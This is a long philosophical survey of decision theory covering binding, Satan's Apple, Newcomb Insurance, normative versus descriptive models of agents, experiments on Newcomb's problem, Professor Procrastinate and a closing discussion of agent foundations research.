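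Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen for how they connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. The connection looks weak here. The stranger who rescues Parfit's hitchhiker cares whether she will pay him, but nobody in Kavka's story wants anyone to drink the toxin. McClennen's practical argument shows that it would be good to be resolute, as Parfit would agree, but it doesn't give someone who already has the million a reason to make herself ill.

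Bratman's position seems the most defensible. On this view, a person can reasonably use resolve against a passing change in her preferences. But when her preferences are steady and she wants to be bound only because of how others will react, resolve may not work, and she needs a bet, a contract or a friend who won't return her keys.

### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

In both kinds of case so far, binding helps for reasons outside the decision theory. A case is awkward for decision theory when the agent's preferences are stable and her opponent doesn't respond to predictions of her choice, but she would still give up a great deal to be bound.

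*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) introduces Satan's Apple, in which Eve accepts infinitely many pieces of apple and God expels her from Eden. Piece n adds 1/2ⁿ to her utility, and expulsion subtracts 10. Let S be the total value of the pieces she takes other than piece n.

| | Finitely many other pieces | Infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
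| Take piece n | S + 1/2ⁿ | S + 1/2ⁿ − 10 |
| Decline piece n | S | S − 10 |

Taking the nth piece is better by 1/2ⁿ in both columns, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after n pieces, she would get 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 for ten pieces. The ability to bind herself is therefore worth nearly 10 to her, even though she never changes her mind about apples and Satan's offers don't depend on what he expects her to do. No stopping point is best, since one more piece is always slightly better, but any reasonable one would spare her the −9.

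Her mistake is hard to find. At any moment before the two minutes are up, she has accepted finitely many pieces and could still stop safely, so no particular piece gets her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues give another example without the time limit. Every evening, God offers a man in Purgatory two more days in Heaven later if he first spends one more day in Hell. Each deal is a good one, so he accepts them all and never leaves Hell.

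They reject the idea that such people break some special rule about sequences of choices. People decide one thing at a time, and on this view someone whose every decision is rational can't be faulted. They conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Under Meacham's Binding Principle, which generalises this conclusion, bad results that only such agents suffer don't count against a decision theory.

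The example also bears on the argument that agents without a utility function can be exploited. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* observes that Eve can be money-pumped even though her preferences have no obvious defect. Unless binding or some account of how she deliberates solves the problem, a sure loss does not prove that the loser's preferences are irrational. A defender of money-pump arguments can reply that the academic with circular preferences loses money in three trades, whereas Eve's loss takes infinitely many. This reply preserves the familiar arguments, but the defender must then explain why only finite pumps reveal a fault.

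Meacham describes a case that poses a problem for CDT in finitely many steps. A man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death chose one of the two cities for their appointment, based on a reliable prediction of where the man would go. The man can reach either city in an hour. If he is still outside when night falls in five hours, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death.

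The man sets out for Aleppo. The more confident he becomes that he will arrive, the more confident he becomes that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he should turn round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He walks back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have predicted all this and spent those hours in a tavern. If he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction, he would, even though it wouldn't improve his chance of escaping Death.

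### Meacham's case against the principle

The Binding Principle would excuse CDT for both the wasted afternoon and Eve's expulsion. Meacham thinks it excuses too much, and compares it with a similar principle about chance devices. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin whose result Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving instead of almost none. But the coin puts him in a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice there doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original one.

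Binding also adds options that the original agent lacks. If Eve can only accept or refuse the next piece, pointing out that she would be fine with other choices doesn't settle what she should do. Omniscience would be desirable too, but nobody thinks this entitles a decision theory to give absurd advice to people who lack it.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle, on which a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't excuse standard decision theory, because other theories do avoid the result without binding. Under his committal decision theory, an agent should act as she would initially have wanted to bind herself to act, so Eve should stop after some finite number of pieces. He thinks rules proposed by Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen would also let her avoid the bad result.

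The principle also excuses EDT's losses with the transparent boxes and the bets on the Yankees, because an evidential theorist who could bind herself beforehand would avoid both. But it doesn't excuse CDT's loss in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born, since no binding could then come early enough to help. Causal theorists should dislike this result, because one who uses the principle to explain away Satan's Apple loses one of her best replies to the one-boxers. An evidential theorist would welcome the result, and it doesn't show that the principle is false.

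Meacham is right that the principle, as it stands, addresses a different question. But Arntzenius and colleagues could reasonably reject what his alternative requires of Eve. If her best strategy was to stop after a hundred pieces, she has to turn down the next one, although she would enjoy it and knows that it wouldn't by itself get her expelled. Without a binding device, only her earlier evaluation of strategies stops her from taking it. So a theory can do without binding here only if it sometimes requires an agent to pass up an act that is better whatever else she does. People who two-box do so because they refuse to pass up such acts.

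### Ahmed's insurance game

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed uses this commitment to argue against causal theorists. They take both boxes on the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would have made her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a second one, that an agent shouldn't make a series of choices if she knows in advance that some identifiable alternative series would make her better off. He then describes a game in which CDT violates the second principle.

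In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor has forecast one-boxing. After choosing her boxes, but before opening them, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Choices | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
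|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent works out her second choice first. She trusts the predictor, so she will bet "right" and only needs to compare the two rows that end with that bet. If she is confident that the forecast was one-boxing, she should one-box and expect $125 instead of $25. If she is confident that it was two-boxing, she should two-box and expect $25 instead of −$75. CDT therefore leads her to the first row or the third. But whatever the forecast was, the fourth row pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to accept the original principle about single acts.

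Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the two principles have different support. An agent should make the most of the situation she is in, and she controls only her present choice. Her later choices are, for this purpose, like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent who one-boxes can't get from the first row to the fourth by changing her mind about the boxes, because she would still bet "right" afterwards and get $25.

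This also explains why she has nothing to regret after one-boxing. If she had taken both boxes, she would now be betting "right", so she would not get the $175 she may imagine collecting by taking both boxes and then betting "wrong".

Schwarz admits that the result is surprising. The woman with the tax form acts against her plan because her preferences have changed, but the agent in Newcomb Insurance wants the same thing throughout and learns nothing important between the two choices. One might therefore expect her to carry out the best plan. Schwarz thinks that evaluating plans misrepresents her situation, because it treats her as controlling both choices at once when she controls them one at a time.

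Suppose she had a device that fixed her bet when she chose her boxes, so that she controlled both. No single row would then be a stable choice under CDT. If she leaned towards one-boxing, she would think one-boxing had been forecast, and the fourth row would look best. If she leaned towards two-boxing, the second row would look best. Schwarz calculates that she could settle only when evenly undecided between two rows, a state worth $75. Without the device, deciding to one-box is the best of the stable options, worth $125, so his preferred version of CDT recommends it.

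Under the Binding Principle, this case would not count against CDT, since only agents who can't bind themselves choose a series that is worse than another whatever the forecast. Yet on Schwarz's version of CDT, those agents expect $50 more than agents who can bind themselves. Before the predictor made its forecast, an agent with the binding device would have reason to pay up to $50 to get rid of it.

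## Whether to model an agent as it should choose or as it does

In Newcomb Insurance, the agent has to know how she will later bet before she can sensibly choose her boxes. Ahmed and Schwarz assume that she will bet as a good causal theorist should. If she would in fact panic and bet against the predictor, that assumption will mislead her when she chooses.

A normative model describes how someone ought to bet, and a descriptive model describes how she will bet. Which one to use depends on whether we want to predict other people's choices, predict our own, judge a choice, or set a target. A strong chess program is an excellent standard for judging a beginner's moves, but using it to predict those moves would usually give the wrong answer.

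### A model with wandering attention

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Sotala objects to using one kind of model for everything. He thinks utility functions suit the design of an AI, whose designers want its preferences to be stable and predictable, but don't suit people, whose preferences are neither. He quotes Tim van Gelder, a philosopher of cognitive science, who complained in 1995 that utility theory and most of its variants treat a person's values as fixed, don't explain where those values come from, and leave out deliberation, including its wavering and distress.

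Sotala's alternative is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. They start from ordinary expected utility and relax one assumption at a time, in seven stages. Sotala's example has two options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | +200 | −200 |
| Option B | −500 | +500 |

Suppose state 1 has a 60% chance. Option A is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40 and option B is worth −100, so an expected utility maximiser always picks A.

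Busemeyer and Townsend let the chooser's attention wander, so that on some occasions she thinks mostly about state 2 and picks B. They also let her keep thinking, adding up her impressions until one option is far enough ahead. In a simple version, she thinks about state 1 with probability 0.6 at each moment and otherwise about state 2. A thought about state 1 moves her one step towards A, and a thought about state 2 moves her one step towards B. If she chooses once she is k steps from neutral, she picks A with probability

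0.6ᵏ ÷ (0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ)

Her chance of choosing the better option is 60% if one step is enough, 77% if she needs three and 88% if she needs five. People set a higher threshold for important decisions, so they take longer over them and choose better.

Past experience can also give one option a head start. If she begins two steps towards B, perhaps because she chose it last time, she picks A only 37% of the time with a threshold of three steps, but 72% of the time with a threshold of five. She is therefore more likely to repeat a habitual choice when she is in a hurry and uses a lower threshold.

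The remaining stages let early or late impressions count for more, increase her attention to consequences as the moment of action gets closer, and allow the time each thought takes to vary. Her attention to bad consequences grows faster than her attention to good ones, which could explain why someone signs up for a parachute jump and then balks at the door of the plane.

Sotala admits that he had discovered the theory only two days earlier. He also notes that it still treats the payoffs themselves as constant, whereas he thinks people's payoffs change.

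### Whether a simpler model is good enough

One commenter replied that economists predict behaviour quite well with a much simpler model than decision field theory. They predict, for example, that people will buy less of something when its price rises and that rent ceilings will cause shortages. He doubted that success in artificial laboratory tests justified the theory's extra complexity. Another commenter called the prediction about prices trivial and asked for one about how a particular person would behave.

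The two were thinking of different forecasts. If a thousand customers each pick A 77% of the time, a shop can plan for about 770 sales of A without knowing anything about attention. To forecast whether one hurried customer will repeat last week's choice, it needs to know her habits and how long she will think. Sotala agreed that simple utility functions are sometimes useful for modelling people, as long as we remember they are simplified.

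Adding randomness to a model can improve its forecasts of how often each outcome will occur, despite a further objection that it can't improve predictions. For example, a model that always gives five is useless for forecasting how often each number will come up in many throws of a die. The objection does hold if we have to guess a single throw, since always guessing five does as well as anything else.

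When someone else asked whether he doubted that utility functions describe people's behaviour or their values, Sotala said he was suspicious of both but had mainly been thinking of values. One reader, though, found decision field theory encouraging on this point, because it separates what a person wants from noise and shifts of attention. In the example above, the payoffs are the same however long she thinks. She could regard her occasional choice of B as a lapse, and not as evidence of what she wants, if a psychologist could recover those payoffs from her choices. This would support Tyler's claim that thinking in terms of a utility function can clarify a person's goals, even if their choices waver.

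The same reader worried that this was too optimistic because of prospect theory, a descriptive theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people value changes from a reference point, usually their present situation, and losses count about twice as much as gains. The *Prospect Theory* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of twins, Andy and Bobbie, with identical tastes and identical jobs. One can have a $10,000 raise and the other an extra day of holiday each month. Both are indifferent between the two, so they toss a coin, and Andy gets the raise. Their employer then offers each twin $500 to swap.

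If they maximise a utility function over outcomes, they will swap and be $500 better off. But if Andy counts losses double, he weighs what he gives up at 2 × $10,000 = $20,000. He gains holidays worth $10,000 plus the $500, so the swap is worth −$9,500 to him. Bobbie's calculation is the same, so they both refuse.

According to the textbook, prospect theory predicts human decisions better, but this doesn't make it the best basis for an artificial agent's choices. An agent that deals with people should take into account how they reason without having to reason that way itself. If Andy wants to set himself a target, he has the harder task of deciding whether his reluctance to swap belongs in his utility function. It is a mistake he should leave out if he would soon stop missing the money, but if he would miss it for years, the harm is real and should count. Prospect theory can predict that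 he will refuse to swap, but he still has to work out how long he would miss the money.

### What people do in Newcomb's problem

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three older studies of Newcomb's problem. In 1974, after *Scientific American* discussed the arguments on both sides, 652 readers sent in their choices. Of these, 483 (74%) would have taken one box, but the readers were not a random sample. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson ran a controlled study in which 17 of 19 people chose one box, but some of them may have thought that their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

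To make such backwards causation less plausible, Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, replaced the predictor with a computer program. Forty people who had already answered questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma got one more chance to collect points. The experimenters told them that the program had predicted their choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. With these prizes, EDT recommends taking only Box B if the program is more than 54% accurate. In the experiment, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both boxes.

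Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something that they don't really believe they can influence. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that the experiment was not a genuine Newcomb problem. The participants seem to have believed what they heard about the program, but without good grounds, and it is unclear whether they were rationally convinced, after choosing, that its advertised accuracy applied to them in particular. These doubts matter more for judging whether the participants chose rationally than for forecasting what people will do, because people act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are well founded.

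*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds two experiments, which gave opposite results. In both, a game show host offers the contestant $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether she will take it, and has put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. The machine has made two million predictions without a mistake.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
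|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People left after checks on attention and understanding | 99 | 92 |
| One-boxed | 84 (85%) | 31 (34%) |
| Two-boxed | 15 (15%) | 61 (66%) |

For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine used information collected before the show, and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, to cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. They think the questions made the larger difference, because Shafir and Tversky had described their program similarly and most of their participants still one-boxed. The researchers suggest that people normally treat a very strong correlation as causal, but stop when they have to think about what happens if the prediction is wrong.

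This is plausible, but the two experiments also recruited people through different websites, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. Both excluded about 71% of the people recruited, and those who failed the checks may choose differently. Still, knowing how the problem was explained to a stranger would probably help someone predict her choice more than knowing which decision theory is correct.

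The researchers also tested whether two-boxers think like causal theorists. They asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen. A causal theorist would hope to learn that she had one-boxed, because she would then almost certainly be rich, even though she thinks two-boxing was the right choice. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment would rather learn that they had two-boxed. Most had apparently made the causal theorist's choice without drawing her distinction between good news and a good act. Some may also have just wanted to hear that they had done what they thought was right.

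One-boxing is no better as evidence of someone's decision theory. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should give some small probability to her choice affecting the contents of the box. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, CDT recommends one-boxing if that probability is above 0.001. So someone who one-boxes might be following EDT, FDT, or CDT with a slight doubt about how the machine works.

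*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment that included a comparison group with no predictor. Participants could give up a guaranteed dollar and take only the box with uncertain contents. Of every 100 people, 41 did so when told that an AI system had predicted their choice, and 26 did so when told that a random wheel had determined the contents. No standard decision theory recommends one-boxing with a wheel, so many one-boxers in such experiments may be confused or indifferent to the small prize. Only the 15-point difference is evidence that people respond to a prediction.

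In another part of the same research, people one-boxed in 27% of cases when an AI was said to have predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. The shift towards one-boxing reduced their earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with always two-boxing.

### Acting for the sake of good news

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people will choose an act because it is a sign of something good that it doesn't cause. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold circulating water, exercise, and then put the arm back in the water. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics, and the experimenters falsely led them to believe that their tolerance of the water was a sign of their health. The experimenters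 told some students that healthy people could tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others that healthy people could tolerate it for less time. The students' tolerance tended to change in whichever direction they thought was healthy.

This has the same structure as the medical version of Newcomb's problem. Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't improve anyone's heart, so under CDT a student should take it out when the discomfort is no longer worth it. If she keeps it in to get good news about her heart, her endurance is a sign of what she wanted to find out and not of her health. It can reassure her only if she doesn't notice what she is doing. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) models this kind of self-deception as people sending signals to themselves.

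The experiment also complicates an argument that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes to Ninan. He points out that people don't usually think they should give up a harmless habit just because it is a sign of disease, and infers that one-boxers aren't following evidential intuitions either. But people may act for the sake of good news in the laboratory and still reject such acts when a philosopher describes them. We should give more weight to what people do when we forecast their behavior, though what they think on reflection may be more relevant to judging a choice.

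Philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem are reflective judgements of this kind. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and 39% two-boxing. Among the 48 respondents who specialised in decision theory, the figures were 21% and 73%.

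The second game-show experiment is consistent with the view that people two-box once they understand the problem, which might support two-boxing as a norm. But specialists may also have learned two-boxing from their teachers, or entered the field because they already found causal reasoning attractive. Stanovich and West (1999) examine why people's choices sometimes differ from normative models. People may be reasoning badly, theorists may be applying the wrong norm, or the two groups may have understood the task differently. We can't tell which of these is true from the percentage of people who one-box.

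### One behaviour and two models

Even if we know exactly what someone will do in a situation, we may not know whether to explain it by her utility function or by her decision rule. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* makes this point with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which a perfect predictor rescues only people who will later pay him one cent. Everyone who gets out of the desert pays, and there are two ways to explain why:

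- The survivor values the predictor's having the cent more than she values keeping it.
- The survivor values only benefits to herself, but has a decision rule that leads her to pay.

The essay calls such a situation a Parfitian filter, because only certain kinds of mind get through it. It argues that evolution filters people in a similar way. Parents who make great sacrifices for their children might care about the children for the children's own sake. Or they might want only their own good, but have a decision rule that led their ancestors to raise children. The same two explanations are possible for people who refuse to betray a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the essay, the decision rule is the better explanation in all these cases because it doesn't require assuming additional values.

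A commenter preferred the opposite explanation, that natural selection gave people a roughly standard decision rule and then adjusted what they wanted. It made them dislike breaking promises, and made them bad at lying and good at reading each other's body language. On this account, the hitchhiker promises sincerely, the driver can see this, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking her word would bother her more than losing the money. He saw no need for a new decision theory to explain this, and thought that parents obviously include their children's welfare in their utility functions.

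The essay describes the competing explanations as observationally equivalent, which is true of its single case, but we can distinguish them by changing the case. Suppose one hitchhiker follows CDT and values keeping her word at $2,000, while another follows FDT and cares only about her life and her money. Each values rescue at $1 million and has promised to pay.

| Situation in town | Values her word, follows CDT | Values only life and money, follows FDT |
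|---|---|---|
| The driver predicted accurately and wants $1,000 | Pays | Pays |
| The driver predicted accurately and wants $50,000 | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| The driver rescues everyone, without predicting, and wants $1,000 | Pays | Doesn't pay |

So the two explanations are equally good for forecasting only while the situation stays the same. The difference between them matters even more when someone wants to set a target. A mother who thinks she looks after her children only because of an inherited decision rule might leave their welfare out of her utility function, which would be a terrible mistake if she loves them.

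The comparison with evolution is also looser than it seems. The driver responds to what the hitchhiker herself will do, whereas a mother exists because her ancestors looked after their children. Neglecting her children now wouldn't make her own birth any less likely. She is more like the man in Schwarz's example who must decide whether to have children, and whose father never predicted his choice.

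Unlike Tyler's wrapper, a useful explanation of an agent's choices makes predictions about cases that we didn't use to construct it.

### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed Professor Procrastinate in 1986. He is the best person to review a certain book, and the editor has asked him to do it. He is perfectly able to write the review, but he tends to put things off. Suppose that the results have these values:

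| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Accepts and never writes it | −5 |
| Declines, so that someone else writes an adequate review | 0 |

If p is the probability that he will write the review after accepting, then accepting has an expected value of

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

This is positive only if p exceeds one third. If he has finished one in five of the reviews he agreed to write, and has no reason to think this one is different, accepting is worth −2 and he should decline.

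Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would do later, so if he would never write the review, he ought to decline. An actualist can still say that accepting and writing the review would be best, and can blame him for being someone who wouldn't write it.

Each view has an awkward consequence. A possibilist has to recommend a step that will predictably leave the editor without a review, much as Meacham's committal decision theory implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar. An actualist seems to let the professor avoid a duty by citing his own laziness.

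In the previous section's terms, the actualist advises him as a sophisticated chooser, while the possibilist's advice works only if he is resolute. He can use both ideas without contradiction. He should judge himself by the standard of accepting and writing the review, which is also a sensible target for the kind of academic he wants to become. But when he answers the editor's email today, he needs to know how likely he is to write it.

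### Predictions as excuses

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White examines when people may use such forecasts of themselves. He begins with a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting. The friend goes wrong by treating his own choice as something to speculate about when he could be making it.

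Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone making a choice should not use a forecast of that choice in making it. Suppose someone lying in bed thinks she will probably stay there. This gives her no reason to stay or to get up, since she can prove the forecast wrong by getting up. White accepts the argument but points out that it applies only to the decision she is making now. The professor isn't deciding today whether to write on some later evening, so he can use a forecast of what he will do then.

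The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that this is still evasive. If writing the review is up to the professor, he should decide to write it rather than consult the evidence about whether he will. White replies that a decision made today may not settle the matter, because the professor may abandon it later. The professor can recognise this and still accept that he will be responsible if he abandons it.

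However, White doesn't think that a person should always choose the option with the highest expected value given her probable failings. He compares two cases. In one, you want to call your mother on Mother's Day but expect that you would say something cruel, so you email her instead. In the other, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre will almost certainly give it away eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. Both people choose the second-best option because they don't expect to manage the best one, yet the email seems responsible and Pierre's reasoning seems like an excuse.

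White explains the difference by the reasons you and Pierre act on. You send the email to avoid hurting your mother, which is also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre acts to become popular, which counts against keeping the secret, and a loyal friend would have set that reason aside. White proposes that a person may choose the second-best option only if she can justify it without relying on reasons that the best option would have required her to set aside.

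We can apply this to the professor by supposing that declining would let him go away for a weekend worth 3 to him. If he accepts, he has to stay at home, whether or not he writes anything. He has a 40% chance of writing the review, so accepting is worth 15 × 0.4 − 5 = 1. Declining is worth 3, so he should decline if he maximises expected value. On White's proposal, the weekend doesn't count, because he would give it up if he could trust himself to write the review. Without the weekend, declining is worth 0, so he should accept.

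White notes that his constraint would be trivial if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. The constraint depends on keeping different kinds of reason apart, whereas a utility function adds them together. An agent whose target is to maximise expected utility therefore can't accept his proposal as it stands. She can say that the professor is to blame for having only a 40% chance of writing, but that he shouldn't make this worse by also losing his weekend. This seems right if the 40% is accurate. But someone who wants a weekend away has a motive to underestimate his chance of writing, and White's constraint helps protect against that.

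The professor can also try to change the forecast. Suppose that promising a colleague a draft by Friday would raise his chance of writing from 25% to 50%, and that the embarrassment and effort would lower his utility by 1. Accepting is then worth 15 × 0.5 − 5 − 1 = 1.5, compared with −1.25 without the promise.

White calls such steps agency-supporting acts. In his example, Patty has just stopped smoking but keeps an almost full packet, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. If stopping for good is worth $20,000 to her, throwing the packet away is worth the $10 if it improves her chances by at least 0.05 percentage points. White suspects that calculations like this don't fully explain what is wrong with keeping the packet, since Patty also seems not to be taking her attempt seriously. He is unsure whether this calls for a further rule.

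### The second-best problem

Accepting the review is a step towards the best outcome, but taking only that step leads to the worst one. Economists call this the problem of the second best. If an agent can't meet every condition of an ideal, meeting one more of them may leave her worse off.

One mistake can also protect a person from the consequences of another. A reader of *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* wondered why nobody gets rich by exploiting people's inconsistent preferences, and suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick. An ideal agent would accept such a bet whenever it was favourable. But someone who learned to do this before making her preferences consistent would become easier to exploit.

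The same thing can happen inside a single calculation. Suppose that a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of winning certain bets when the chance is really 50%, and that she counts losses double. She has decided that neither habit belongs in her target. Here is how she would value two bets at each stage of correcting herself:

| | Win 100 or lose 60 | Win 100 or lose 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Both habits | +12, accepts | −36, refuses |
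| Only the overconfidence corrected | −10, refuses | −70, refuses |
| Only the double weight on losses corrected | +36, accepts | +12, accepts |
| Both corrected | +20, accepts | −10, refuses |

Under her target utility function, she should accept the first bet and refuse the second. She already does, because her overconfidence and her attitude to losses roughly cancel out. If she corrects only her overconfidence, she refuses the first bet, which is worth 20. If she corrects only her attitude to losses, she accepts the second, which is worth −10. Having both habits will still lead her to get other bets wrong, so she may have good reason to correct them. But she should first find out how they interact, and she can't learn that from a normative model.

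### Why announcing a target isn't enough

An accurate predictor also needs a descriptive model. If the driver in the desert assumed that everyone follows CDT, he would leave behind many people who would have paid him. If he believed everything people told him about their principles, he would rescue many who wouldn't pay.

With a driver who is right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, a disposition to pay is worth $899,100 to the hitchhiker and a disposition not to pay is worth $100,000. If r is the probability that she really would pay, her prospects are worth

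899,100r + 100,000(1 − r) = 100,000 + 799,100r

Announcing that her target is to be someone who pays gains her nothing if r stays the same, whereas becoming 10 percentage points more likely to pay gains her $79,910. An announcement can help indirectly, for example if the embarrassment of breaking a public promise makes her more likely to keep it. It would also help with a gullible driver, but his predictions would soon become inaccurate.

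The change has to come early enough for the predictor to detect it. In the second game-show experiment, the machine collected its information before the contestant arrived, so a resolution she made in the studio would have come too late. A target is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can expect while she still falls short of it. If the hitchhiker has decided to become a payer but r is still only 0.2, her prospects are worth $259,820, and she should plan her journey using that figure.

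### Two branches of research on artificial agents

Matt MacDermott's *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023) applies the distinction to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they work. Researchers in the normative branch want to know how to build an ideal agent in principle. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power that stands outside its environment, and ask what an ideal agent would be like if it were part of the world. Researchers in the descriptive branch, such as John Wentworth, try to understand agents that already exist.

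The most ambitious descriptive goal is to take a purely physical description of a system, such as the weights of a neural network or a model of every cell in a squirrel, and work out what goals and beliefs the system has, if any. Researchers who could do this might be able to check whether an AI had the goal its designers intended, or even change that goal directly. The most ambitious normative hope was to understand ideal agency well enough to build a safe AI by hand. MacDermott thought this hope had faded by 2023 because ordinary methods of training AI were advancing so quickly.

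He pairs most of the problems in the two branches:

| Problems for an agent or its builder | Problems for someone studying an agent |
|---|---|
| Whether to consider the causal, evidential or logical implications of an act | What counts as an act or an observation in a physical system |
| How to model a world much larger than itself | What parts an agent has, such as goals and a model of the world |
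| How to make sure that its later self or its successors share its goal | How far an agent's goals carry over to its later self or its successors |
| How to stop its own parts from pursuing other goals | When parts or groups of agents are themselves agents |
| No counterpart | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how close they are to the ideal |

A commenter called DragonGod thought the normative branch was largely misguided. He expected that theories developed without data would fail when applied to real systems, and suspected that intelligent systems in our universe don't naturally maximise expected utility. He also preferred to talk about models of intelligent systems, because large general-purpose AI models aren't well described as agents. His objection is good if researchers want to use a normative theory to forecast what AI systems will do. It has less force if they want a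 standard for judging those systems, since a system's failure to meet a standard doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

Another commenter, leogao, linked to a paper that distinguishes between building agents from the ground up and understanding how agents behave. According to the paper, understanding behaviour is much harder because it requires knowledge of all agents, not just one. MacDermott wasn't convinced, and replied that the two tasks require different kinds of knowledge. Writing a perfect chess program requires knowing the rules of chess, but someone could begin to summarise how an existing program plays just by watching its games.
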